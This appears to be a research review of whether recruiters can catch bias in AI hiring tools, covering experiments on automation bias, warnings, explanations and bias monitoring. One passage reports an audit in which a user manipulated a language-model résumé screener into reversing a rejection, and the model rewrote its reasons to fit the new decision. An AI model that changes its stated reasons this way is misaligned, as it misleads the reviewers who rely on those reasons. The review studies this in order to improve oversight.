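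The experiment only partly supports the claim about effort. Recruiters with the 85% AI worked about as long as those with no AI, so the good AI did not clearly reduce their effort. The two AI groups differed because the mediocre AI made recruiters work longer, though they did not open significantly more sections of each application than the others did.

Dell'Acqua's best-known claim, that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, is less well supported. On yes-or-no decisions, the two groups' accuracy differed by a percentage point, well within chance (p = .52). The claim depends on the measure that gives extra credit for confidence in right answers, and the p-value there was .05 or .06, depending on the statistical controls. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the result would replicate. He points out that the instructions for the two groups differed by only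 a number and a few words, such as "very well" in place of "well". He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

The adherence figure for the 75%-accurate AI is also odd. Someone who ignored that AI and was right 72% of the time would agree with it by chance in about 61% of cases, more than the reported 53%. Combined with the accuracy figure, 53% would mean that recruiters overruled about 95% of the AI's mistakes, which seems implausibly high for people who got more than a quarter of decisions wrong on their own. The paper may have counted something other than simple agreement.

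Collins draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time alone, but recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. They often overruled it, mostly for the worse. An employer can't assume that a recruiter who overrules an AI is correcting a mistake.

Dell'Acqua did not study group bias, but his results suggest that recruiters could miss it in an accurate tool, the kind employers want, because they check accurate tools less than mediocre ones. If the tool's bias mainly affects close calls between candidates, a busy recruiter will have little reason to check those recommendations. The Washington reviewers knew nothing about their AI's record, so recruiters who have seen a tool perform well for a year might follow it more than those reviewers did.

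Heavier workloads also push recruiters toward accepting the AI's advice. According to Stanford HAI, companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. In Dell'Acqua's model, a heavier workload amounts to an increase in the effort of reading. If that effort rises from 0.1 to 0.3, reading is worth only 0.7, and the recruiter accepts advice from an AI with just 75% confidence.

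### Reviewers who saw an AI's scores

Advice can have a large effect on professionals even when they seem to disregard it. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job and paid 507 people in the US technology industry $20 each to rate four of the applicants from 0 to 100. About 84% of these reviewers had a role in hiring at work. The reviewers knew their ratings would help decide who went through to the next stage.

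Some reviewers saw each applicant's interview answers, background and first name. Others also saw a score from a commercial AI tool. Another group saw neither the name nor the score.

Reviewers who saw names but no AI scores gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6. Those who saw no names rated men and women equally, so the gap probably reflects bias against women. When reviewers also saw AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer significant. The AI's scores averaged 30 for men and 32 for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

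The AI tool's presence lowered the reviewers' average rating from 73.1 to 56.3, about two-fifths of the way to the tool's own average of 31.3. Only 8% of their ratings fell within five points of its score, so an employer who counted only how often staff agreed with the tool would have wrongly concluded that they ignored it.

The result for women is less certain than the summary suggests. A gap can be significant in one group and not in another by chance alone, and when Avery and colleagues compared the two gaps directly, the average difference between them was not significant (p = .22). The difference was significant near the top of the scale, at 6.6 points for the 90th percentile (p = .02), and high ratings matter most for getting hired.

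Reviewers who believed that men are better web developers changed the most. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without AI scores, but only 0.6 points lower with the scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it is the best evidence so far for Wilson's hope that a fair tool can make prejudiced reviewers fairer. The Joint Research Centre's fair AI did not reduce German professionals' preference for Germans. This may be because it did not grade nationality, while the web developer tool gave each woman a score that a sceptical reviewer had to disagree with in order to rate her lower.

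This experiment did not include a biased AI. Avery and colleagues instead calculated the effect of one, and concluded that it would have to be "substantially biased against women" to leave fewer women among the top applicants than hiring without AI. The calculation also counts the extra women who finished their applications because they expected an AI to assess them. It assumes that reviewers would give a biased tool's scores as much weight as they gave a fair tool's. The Washington results make that plausible, but an experiment on human review would need to test it.

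### Feeling in control

Recruiters tend to believe that they make the decisions when they use AI. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals in late 2025 about generative AI. Most described it as a help with minor tasks, but many of them rarely checked what it produced.

One recruiter used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants. She said she could move those applicants on to an interview "almost blindly", yet she felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it to. Another let a tool filter applicants and saw no need to double-check the ones it removed. Laws and vendors rely on recruiters being able to overrule the AI. Both of these recruiters can, but they seldom look at the cases where they would need to.

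The AI also influenced choices before any recommendation existed. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews for the managers who made the final choice. One recruiter said that people very rarely checked a summary against the transcript. If an AI writes a scoring guide that gives points for unbroken careers, a recruiter who applies it faithfully will tend to favour men, with no biased recommendation to reject. The experiments don't cover this influence, because the experimenters wrote the job descriptions and reviewers saw the résumés themselves.

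Some pressures came from management. One recruiter's company wanted every department to use AI more in the coming year, which makes it harder for recruiters to overrule an AI tool every day.

Recruiters also resisted the AI, but not in a way that would remove bias. They had become suspicious of perfect matches because many applicants now use AI to fit their résumés to the advertisement. Several relied instead on gut instinct and on whether someone would suit the company's culture. One admitted that this left a lot of room for her own bias. Recruiters who distrust both the résumé and the tool may well follow the AI less, but they then choose according to their own preferences.

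Interviews can't measure rates of adherence or pass-through. Surati and colleagues approached 560 people, looked only for recruiters who already used generative AI, and relied on what those recruiters remembered and were willing to say. Recruiters who check carefully may also have less to say about it. Strikingly, though, recruiters volunteered accounts of unchecked filtering in the same interviews where they said they made the final decision. Reviewers in the experiments had a fixed set of candidates and nothing else to do, so they probably looked at rejected candidates more than some of these recruiters do.

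### How biased real tools are

How much bias reaches applicants depends on how biased the AI's recommendations are. Wilson and colleagues set their moderate level of bias using a method from a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan. In both studies, researchers ran models on résumés they had assembled, so neither shows how employers' tools affect real applicants.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues have since examined a hiring tool in use, as they report for Stanford HAI, with one vendor's recommendations on 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. For each posting, they checked whether the tool recommended any racial group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group.

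About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to a position where it did so for their group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

The commercial tool's bias is serious, but it looks milder than the bias in the Washington experiment. In the models behind that experiment's moderate condition, White candidates took about 83% of the top places when compared with Black candidates. With equal numbers of each, the Black selection rate would be about a fifth of the White one. With the commercial tool, about a quarter of Black applicants had applied to a position where the ratio fell below four-fifths. The 40,000 lost recommendations equal 1% of all applications in the data.

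The comparison is rough. The four-fifths rule doesn't account for qualifications, so real differences between applicants could hide bias at some positions and exaggerate it at others, while the Washington models scored the same work histories with different names. The vendor's tool may also differ from newer tools that use language models, a part of the market that Stanford HAI describes as fast-changing.

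If real bias is usually milder, it harms each applicant less than the Washington rates imply. But reviewers may still let through as large a share of it, since the Washington reviewers filtered out moderate bias no better than severe bias.

Another difficulty is that a real tool's bias can change direction from one job to the next. When the researchers pooled all of the vendor's recommendations, the disparity disappeared. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The AI recommends 20 people from group A and 40 from group B for the warehouse job, and the reverse for the finance job. For each job, one group's recommendation rate is half the other's. Across both jobs, the AI has recommended 60 people from each group, so a recruiter who handled both and checked only the totals would see no disparity.

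Bias can also run in the opposite direction from the one people expect. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI assessed the same interviews with applicants for technology jobs. The AI scored women and under-represented minorities higher than the recruiters did, and shortlists based on its scores had over 10 percentage points more women. Its scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later.

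With a tool like that, a recruiter who resists the AI's advice could leave women worse off. The study compared the AI with recruiters but did not test recruiters who had seen the AI's scores, so it can't show how often this would happen. It also covered interviews, which give an AI much more information than a résumé does. Still, it gives a reason not to treat every departure from an AI's advice as a gain for fairness.

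### Applicants the reviewer never sees

In the Washington and Joint Research Centre experiments, reviewers saw every candidate and could choose those the AI had advised against. A screening tool often passes on only a shortlist, so even a perfectly fair reviewer cannot correct the tool's bias against candidates it left out.

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 equally qualified people from group B apply. The AI passes 75 from A and 25 from B to the reviewer. If she has no preference between the groups and picks 20 people to interview, she will take 15 from A and 5 from B on average.

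The reviewer's own choices were unbiased, since everyone on the AI's list had a one-in-five chance of an interview. But among all applicants, 3% of group A and 1% of group B got an interview. Group A received three-quarters of the interviews, the same share as on the AI's list, and would have received half without the AI. Pass-through is therefore 1, even though the reviewer never saw a recommendation for one candidate over another.

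To interview 10 people from each group, she would have to pick 10 of the 75 from A and 10 of the 25 from B, choosing B's candidates at three times the rate of A's (40% against 13.3%). If she only doubled the rate for B, A would get about 12 interviews and B about 8, and B's overall rate would still be two-thirds of A's. To reach the four-fifths mark, she would need to choose B's candidates at 2.4 times A's rate.

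Few reviewers would do this, and it is not obvious they should. All 100 people on the list are equally good, so a reviewer who did would be turning down members of group A because of their group. She would also need to know how many people from each group had applied, which she can't tell from the shortlist alone. If 750 applicants had come from A and 250 from B, the same list of 75 from A and 25 from B would have been fair.

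The better remedy is to look at some of the 900 people the AI left out. They include 475 people from group B, all as well qualified as those on the list. The Danish recruiters could do something like this because they searched the whole database after seeing the AI's suggestions. Recruiters who receive only the shortlist don't have that option, and those who trust their filter won't look at the people it left out.

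This difference skews the results in a clearer direction than any of the others. Reviewers who see only the candidates the AI selected lose most of their chances to correct it. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well human review protects against bias when a tool filters candidates first.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the studies so far combines working recruiters, real vacancies, random assignment and a biased tool. An employer could not ethically add bias to a tool that affects real people's chances. But it could measure the bias in the tool it already uses and test that tool against a version the vendor has corrected, so that no applicant would face a worse tool than the current one.

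The trial would assign vacancies at random to five arrangements:

- Recruiters see every applicant and get no advice from an AI.
- They see every applicant, with recommendations from the current tool.
- They see every applicant, with recommendations from the corrected tool.
- They see only the current tool's shortlist.
- They see only the corrected tool's shortlist.

The arrangement without AI would be the baseline for measuring pass-through. Comparing the current tool with the corrected one would show how much of the bias carries over into who is invited to interview. Comparing full lists with shortlists would show how much protection against that bias is lost when recruiters cannot see every candidate.

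Independent experts would also rate a sample of applicants, including rejected ones, without seeing names or the AI's advice. To answer the objection about ties, the researchers could then use these ratings to separate cases where the candidates were about equally qualified from cases where the AI recommended a weaker one. Because a real tool may favour different groups in different jobs, the researchers could also check whether recruiters are more likely to follow its advice when it favours the group they already prefer.

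The trial would have to be large. Suppose recruiters choose evenly between two groups on their own, and the researchers want to tell a pass-through of 0.8 from one of 0.5. If the tool favours group A in 75% of choices, the share of recruiters' choices going to A would differ by 7.5 percentage points between the two pass-throughs, and about 700 choices in each arrangement would be enough by the usual statistical standards. If the tool favours A in about 56% of choices, which only just breaches the four-fifths rule, the difference is less than two points and each arrangement needs about 14,000 choices, or more if the same recruiters make many of them. Few employers fill that many comparable jobs, but Jobindex's recruiters handled 58,765 vacancies in just over two years, and the vendor in the Stanford study screened 4 million applications.

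## Whether reviewers can notice bias, and what helps them

To correct an AI's bias on purpose, a reviewer first has to notice it, and a single slate of candidates seldom provides enough evidence. Suppose a tool chooses between equally qualified candidates from groups A and B and recommends the one from A 75% of the time, close to the moderate bias in the Washington experiment. An unbiased tool would do so 50% of the time. If a reviewer initially thinks her tool is equally likely to be biased towards A or unbiased, seeing it recommend one candidate from A should raise her estimate that it is biased from 50% to only 60% (0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5)). Studying the résumés for longer would not help her, because the candidates are equally qualified and either choice is defensible.

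Even severe bias may not be obvious from a single slate. The severely biased AI in the Washington experiment recommended two men of the same race, but a tool that picked two of the four qualified men at random would do that on a third of slates.

### How many recommendations it takes

A reviewer could do better by counting. The usual statistical standards call for a test that wrongly accuses an even-handed tool at most 5% of the time (the significance level) and catches a tilted one at least 80% of the time (the power). For a tool that recommends A 75% of the time, the standard approximation for the number of recommendations needed is

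n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)]² ≈ 29

The 5% and 80% standards correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations. The square roots measure how much chance affects an unbiased tool and a biased one, and the divisor is the difference between their rates.

An exact calculation gives about the same answer. Over 30 recommendations, an even-handed tool picks an average of 15 people from A, and picks 21 or more from either group 4.3% of the time. The tilted tool averages 22.5 from A and picks 21 or more from A 80.3% of the time. The table shows that a shorter record reveals little about whether a tool is tilted.

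| Recommendations seen | Number for one group that would raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm with an even-handed tool | Chance of catching the tilted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None is enough | – | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 3.1% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.1% | 24.4% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.1% | 61.7% |
| 30 | 21 | 4.3% | 80.3% |

These figures assume that the recommendations are independent, but recommendations for a single vacancy are not, because they all depend on the same job description. If the tool overvalues a phrase from that description that men use more often, it will do so for every applicant, and 30 recommendations will show little about how it treats people applying for other jobs.

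A recruiter who meets one such close choice a month would need two and a half years to collect 30, and would have to write each one down. A personnel department with 30 such recruiters would collect 30 in a month. Participants in the German experiment saw only four matched pairs, so it is not very surprising that nearly 60% of those with the biased algorithm failed to report its bias.

Milder bias takes far more data to detect. If the tool recommends A 56% of the time, just enough to breach the four-fifths rule, the same formula shows that detecting the bias would take about 540 recommendations. Many employers would never collect that many from comparable choices, though a vendor with hundreds of clients would.

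Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that one decision cannot establish that a person is biased, though a record of many decisions may reveal it.

### What a remedy has to change

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology and law. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. With moderate bias, a reviewer fails at the first step because her screen doesn't show the information she needs. Most proposed remedies try to make her more attentive or more sceptical, which helps only if she has that information.

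A remedy can also work by making reviewers rely less on all of the AI's recommendations. If reviewers choose evenly on their own, the AI recommends A 75% of the time, and pass-through is 0.8, reviewers will choose A 70% of the time. A remedy that halves pass-through lowers this to 60%.

In another office, reviewers choose A 60% of the time on their own, and the AI is even-handed. With a pass-through of 0.8, its advice brings them down to 52%. The same measure that would protect applicants from the biased tool in the first office would leave these reviewers at 56%, because they would follow the fair AI less. It would also make reviewers ignore more of the AI's good judgements about ability.

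To find out whether a remedy specifically reduces reliance on biased advice, researchers need to test it with both a biased and a fair AI, each with a comparison group that doesn't get the remedy. The Washington experiment came close to this design. Taking an implicit association test made people's choices less stereotyped, but the effect was not detectably different when the AI was biased. Researchers have tested the other remedies less rigorously or not at all.

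### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of warnings in hiring. At a university in Graz, Austria, 93 people played personnel managers. About 90% were full-time students, mostly of psychology. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's fit.

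The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

One group got basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. A third read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

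The warning about errors led people to check more on some measures. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of about 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the basic group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the basic group. But they did not choose clearly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable people in each task, while the basic group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. These differences could easily be due to chance.

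The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices.

Warned participants did rate their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 for those who weren't warned. An employer who asked staff whether the warning had helped would probably get a misleading answer.

Kupfer and colleagues still recommend warning people about errors to improve decisions, mainly because participants who looked harder at the applicants' pages tended to choose better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. This may be because careful people both check more and choose better. If checking itself had made the difference, the warned group should have improved too. However, the basic group already found more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement, so a harder task might reveal a benefit.

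The experiment also used errors that people could see, since a reviewer can tell from a résumé that an applicant lacks a required qualification. When an AI favours men in close choices, no single man's résumé shows a mistake, so making a reviewer open more pages would not reveal the bias.

*The application of AI in digital HRM*, by Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, reports a related experiment. People who searched the applicants' information more intensively selected better candidates. Neither priming them to feel responsible nor explaining the AI's possible shortcomings changed the link between how they searched and how well they chose.

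Changing how the AI's ratings were displayed also made little difference. Half of Kupfer's participants saw one overall matching score for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose about equally well.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest a stronger form of training, in which the employer programs deliberate errors into the tool and points them out when reviewers miss them. In earlier experiments on industrial process control, people who had experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards. None of the hiring experiments described here tested this. Such training would probably lower reliance on all of the tool's advice, because trainees would learn that the tool makes mistakes but not which group those mistakes hurt.

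These results bear on the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act does not explain how to do that or how to prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will simply notify overseers about the bias. In Graz, such a notice increased clicks without clearly improving choices. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the employer controls workload, training and the working environment, which all affect automation bias. They want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and employers accountable.

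### Explanations of the AI's output

Unlike a warning, an explanation could give a reviewer a specific reason to object, such as that the tool marked a candidate down because of the word "wife".

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 600 members of the public recruited on Prolific. Each participant read 14 short biographies, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and earned a small bonus for every right answer. Sorting people by occupation is a step in finding candidates online, but it is not the same as choosing whom to interview.

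An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It was right about eight people and wrong about six, and all six errors fitted gender stereotypes. It wrongly identified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. The others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most. One group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". The researchers had trained one model on each vocabulary and picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone got the same recommendations, with the same bias, and only the highlighting differed.

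Neither kind of explanation helped people find the AI's mistakes. People classified 59.5% of the biographies correctly without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who always followed the AI would have classified 57% correctly.

The explanations changed how errors were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations that highlighted gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while those that highlighted job-related words widened it.

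People who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin. They became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. Participants who thought the AI least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overruled 31%, but the first group was no better at spotting errors.

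The results for people who saw job-related words are more worrying for an employer. Their AI was as biased as everyone else's, but its explanations seemed legitimate, and the gaps between men and women were wider than among people who saw no explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that someone could design explanations to mislead people in this way. A vendor could also mislead people by accident if it showed whichever words its model uses.

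The result for gendered words is somewhat more hopeful than the accuracy figures suggest. When reviewers have to identify whether someone is a professor or a teacher, each override is either right or wrong. But when a man and a woman are equally good candidates, switching from the man to the woman is not an error, and it partly offsets a bias towards men. An explanation that reveals a bias towards one group might therefore help with close choices, even if it doesn't help reviewers judge ability.

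Explanations would help correct biased advice only if they revealed the bias and reviewers acted on it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who were told that their AI favoured men followed it no less than others followed a fair one.

A more direct approach is to show reviewers an estimate of the tool's bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested this with 48 members of the public who made parole decisions. With the estimate, they showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but were only marginally fairer than when they had AI advice without the estimate.

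The researchers balanced the AI's recommendations, so participants had no biased advice to resist. A random number generator set how biased the display said the AI was. The display may have worked as a general reminder to be fair, so the result doesn't show that people would discount advice from a tool that really favoured one group.

#### When a language model writes the reasons

Newer screening tools can write out their reasons instead of highlighting words, but these reasons may be less useful to a recruiter than they look, because a model can change them along with its decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models as résumé screeners, gives an example in which a user inside the company got the model to shortlist a candidate it had rejected. The model had first judged that the résumé lacked the required qualifications, but it now judged that the same résumé met them.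 A reviewer who was shown only the final version would have seen a reason that matched the decision.

In other cases, the decision changed while the model's account of the résumé stayed the same. A careful reader could notice this contradiction, but someone who skimmed the explanation might miss it.

The audit examined deliberate manipulation, not group bias, and it did not test reviewers. No experiment described here tests whether a language model's written reasons help people resist biased hiring recommendations. Schoeffer's results give some reason for pessimism, because a fluent paragraph about skills and experience resembles the job-related highlights that made outcomes less equal.

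*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes part of the experiment that employers need. It would compare people working alone, people with an AI's prediction, and people with a prediction and reasons tied to evidence. Researchers would also have to vary which group the AI favoured. Otherwise, they could find that written reasons made people follow the AI more, but not whether that made their choices better or worse.

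### Choosing first and taking longer

A reviewer could record her own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. She would then have to read the résumés herself, and the AI could not shape her first impression of them.

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, studied different versions of automated support for choosing personnel. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people who saw an automated ranking before they could read about the candidates were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own ability than people who saw the ranking afterwards. These findings concern how reviewers feel about the work. No hiring experiment described here has tested whether choosing before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces how much of its group bias carries over into reviewers' decisions.

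Choosing before seeing the AI's recommendation would probably reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike, since people may be reluctant to abandon a choice they have already recorded. Reviewers with their own preferences, such as the German professionals who favoured Germans, would have more chance to act on them. Choosing first also takes time, and an employer who bought a tool to avoid reading every application will not welcome a rule that requires reviewers to read them all.

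Even if the practice never changes a decision, it gives the employer a record of what reviewers would have done without the AI. The employer could then calculate pass-through from reviewers' first and final choices, though the figure would be less reliable if reviewers rushed their first choice because they knew advice was coming.

The hiring experiments described here also don't show whether giving reviewers more time helps, because none of them randomly gave some reviewers longer than others to assess a biased AI's recommendations. Kupfer's participants who spent longer on the applicants' pages chose better, but they decided for themselves how long to spend, so the extra time may not be why.

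Extra time could help reviewers find a qualification that the AI had missed, but it would not reveal that the AI favored one of two equally qualified candidates, because even careful reading would show no difference in their qualifications.

It may also be impractical. *Better Together* (2025) reports two field experiments on AI interviews in recruitment. In the first, each recruiter had at most 266 candidates to review and could evaluate every application in detail. In the second, recruiters received thousands of applications and had to filter them by rules of thumb. At two minutes each, 266 applications take about nine hours, and 3,000 take 100 hours. An employer with thousands of applications would need more recruiters, fewer applicants or a different safeguard.

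### Testing the tool and keeping records

Moderate bias shows up in pooled recommendations, so an employer can look for it there instead of relying on reviewers to notice it. The employer can do this before the tool has assessed a real applicant. A tester submits pairs of résumés that differ only in names or other signs of group membership, and counts how often the tool prefers each group. Detecting that a tool favors one group 56% of the time takes 540 comparisons, which are easy to produce this way but might take a small employer decades to collect from real vacancies.

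The value of a bias test depends partly on who runs it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares the accuracy and bias of several language models with those of the researchers' own hiring model. This can be informative, but a buyer would want the comparison repeated by someone whose product isn't being tested. Asking the models themselves would not replace independent testing. *BiasLab* (2026), which measured language models' leanings on workplace questions, found that they uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, and advises organisations not to rely on a model's own view when deciding whether to adopt it.

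Testing a tool in advance covers only the groups and signals that the tester thinks to vary. It also cannot show how reviewers will respond to the tool's advice, and in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, reviewers' responses varied from model to model. An employer therefore also needs to record what happens after the tool goes into use.

The employer should record each stage separately, as Kaya and Bogers did for Jobindex, to see whether a gap comes from the tool or the staff. It should also keep separate counts for each kind of job, since opposite biases can cancel out in the total.

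Overrides need the same breakdown by group. Suppose equal numbers of people from A and B apply, and a fair tool recommends 60 from each. Reviewers reject 6 of the recommended people from A and 18 from B, and invite nobody in their place. Then 54 people from A and 42 from B get interviews, so B's interview rate is 78% of A's, and the reviewers caused the whole difference. The overall override rate of 20% hides this difference, and an employer might take it as evidence that reviewers think for themselves.

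Another reason not to set staff a target for overrides is that a high override rate is poor evidence of good oversight. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues at 15 service-sector firms, where managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations had worse hires on average. The review adds that this does not prove less human discretion is always better.

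#### Dividing the work of oversight

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to an imagined employer whose AI transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower the score.

The hiring manager checks the sound quality and the rate of transcription errors for each applicant, and can ignore the score and assess the person herself. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups and can stop the tool. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness and can also stop the tool.

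This division gives each person a task they have the evidence to do. The manager can catch a garbled transcript by looking at a single case. If the tool takes a few points off everyone with a certain accent, the pattern will probably be visible only in the technician's totals.

The example illustrates how to plan oversight, and nobody has tested whether the arrangement reduces discrimination. Gaube and colleagues note that the manager could miss problems when there are many applicants and little time. When they worked through the hiring case, they also found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

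#### What monitoring costs

Monitoring detects bias only after some harm has been done. If a tool recommends A in 75% of close choices and reviewers follow it, seven or eight people from group B will have lost out by the time the employer has 30 recommendations to count. Even then, the employer has a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the bias.

An employer who checks many jobs will also get false alarms. At a 5% significance level, checking an unbiased tool across the 87 job categories in the Jobindex data would produce about four false alarms per round. A 1% level would cut that to about one, but detecting a 75% tilt would then take about 45 recommendations instead of about 30.

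The calculation assumes that the candidates in each choice are equally qualified, which real applicants rarely are. An employer therefore has to adjust for differences in qualifications or pay experts to rate a sample without seeing names. The employer also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Kaya and Bogers could infer gender from first names, but race, disability and age are harder to infer, and many applicants would rather not state them.

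A log of recommendations and overrides would also not show any bias from the AI-written scoring guides that Surati and colleagues found recruiters using. To find that bias, an employer would have to compare applicants with the people who got interviews.
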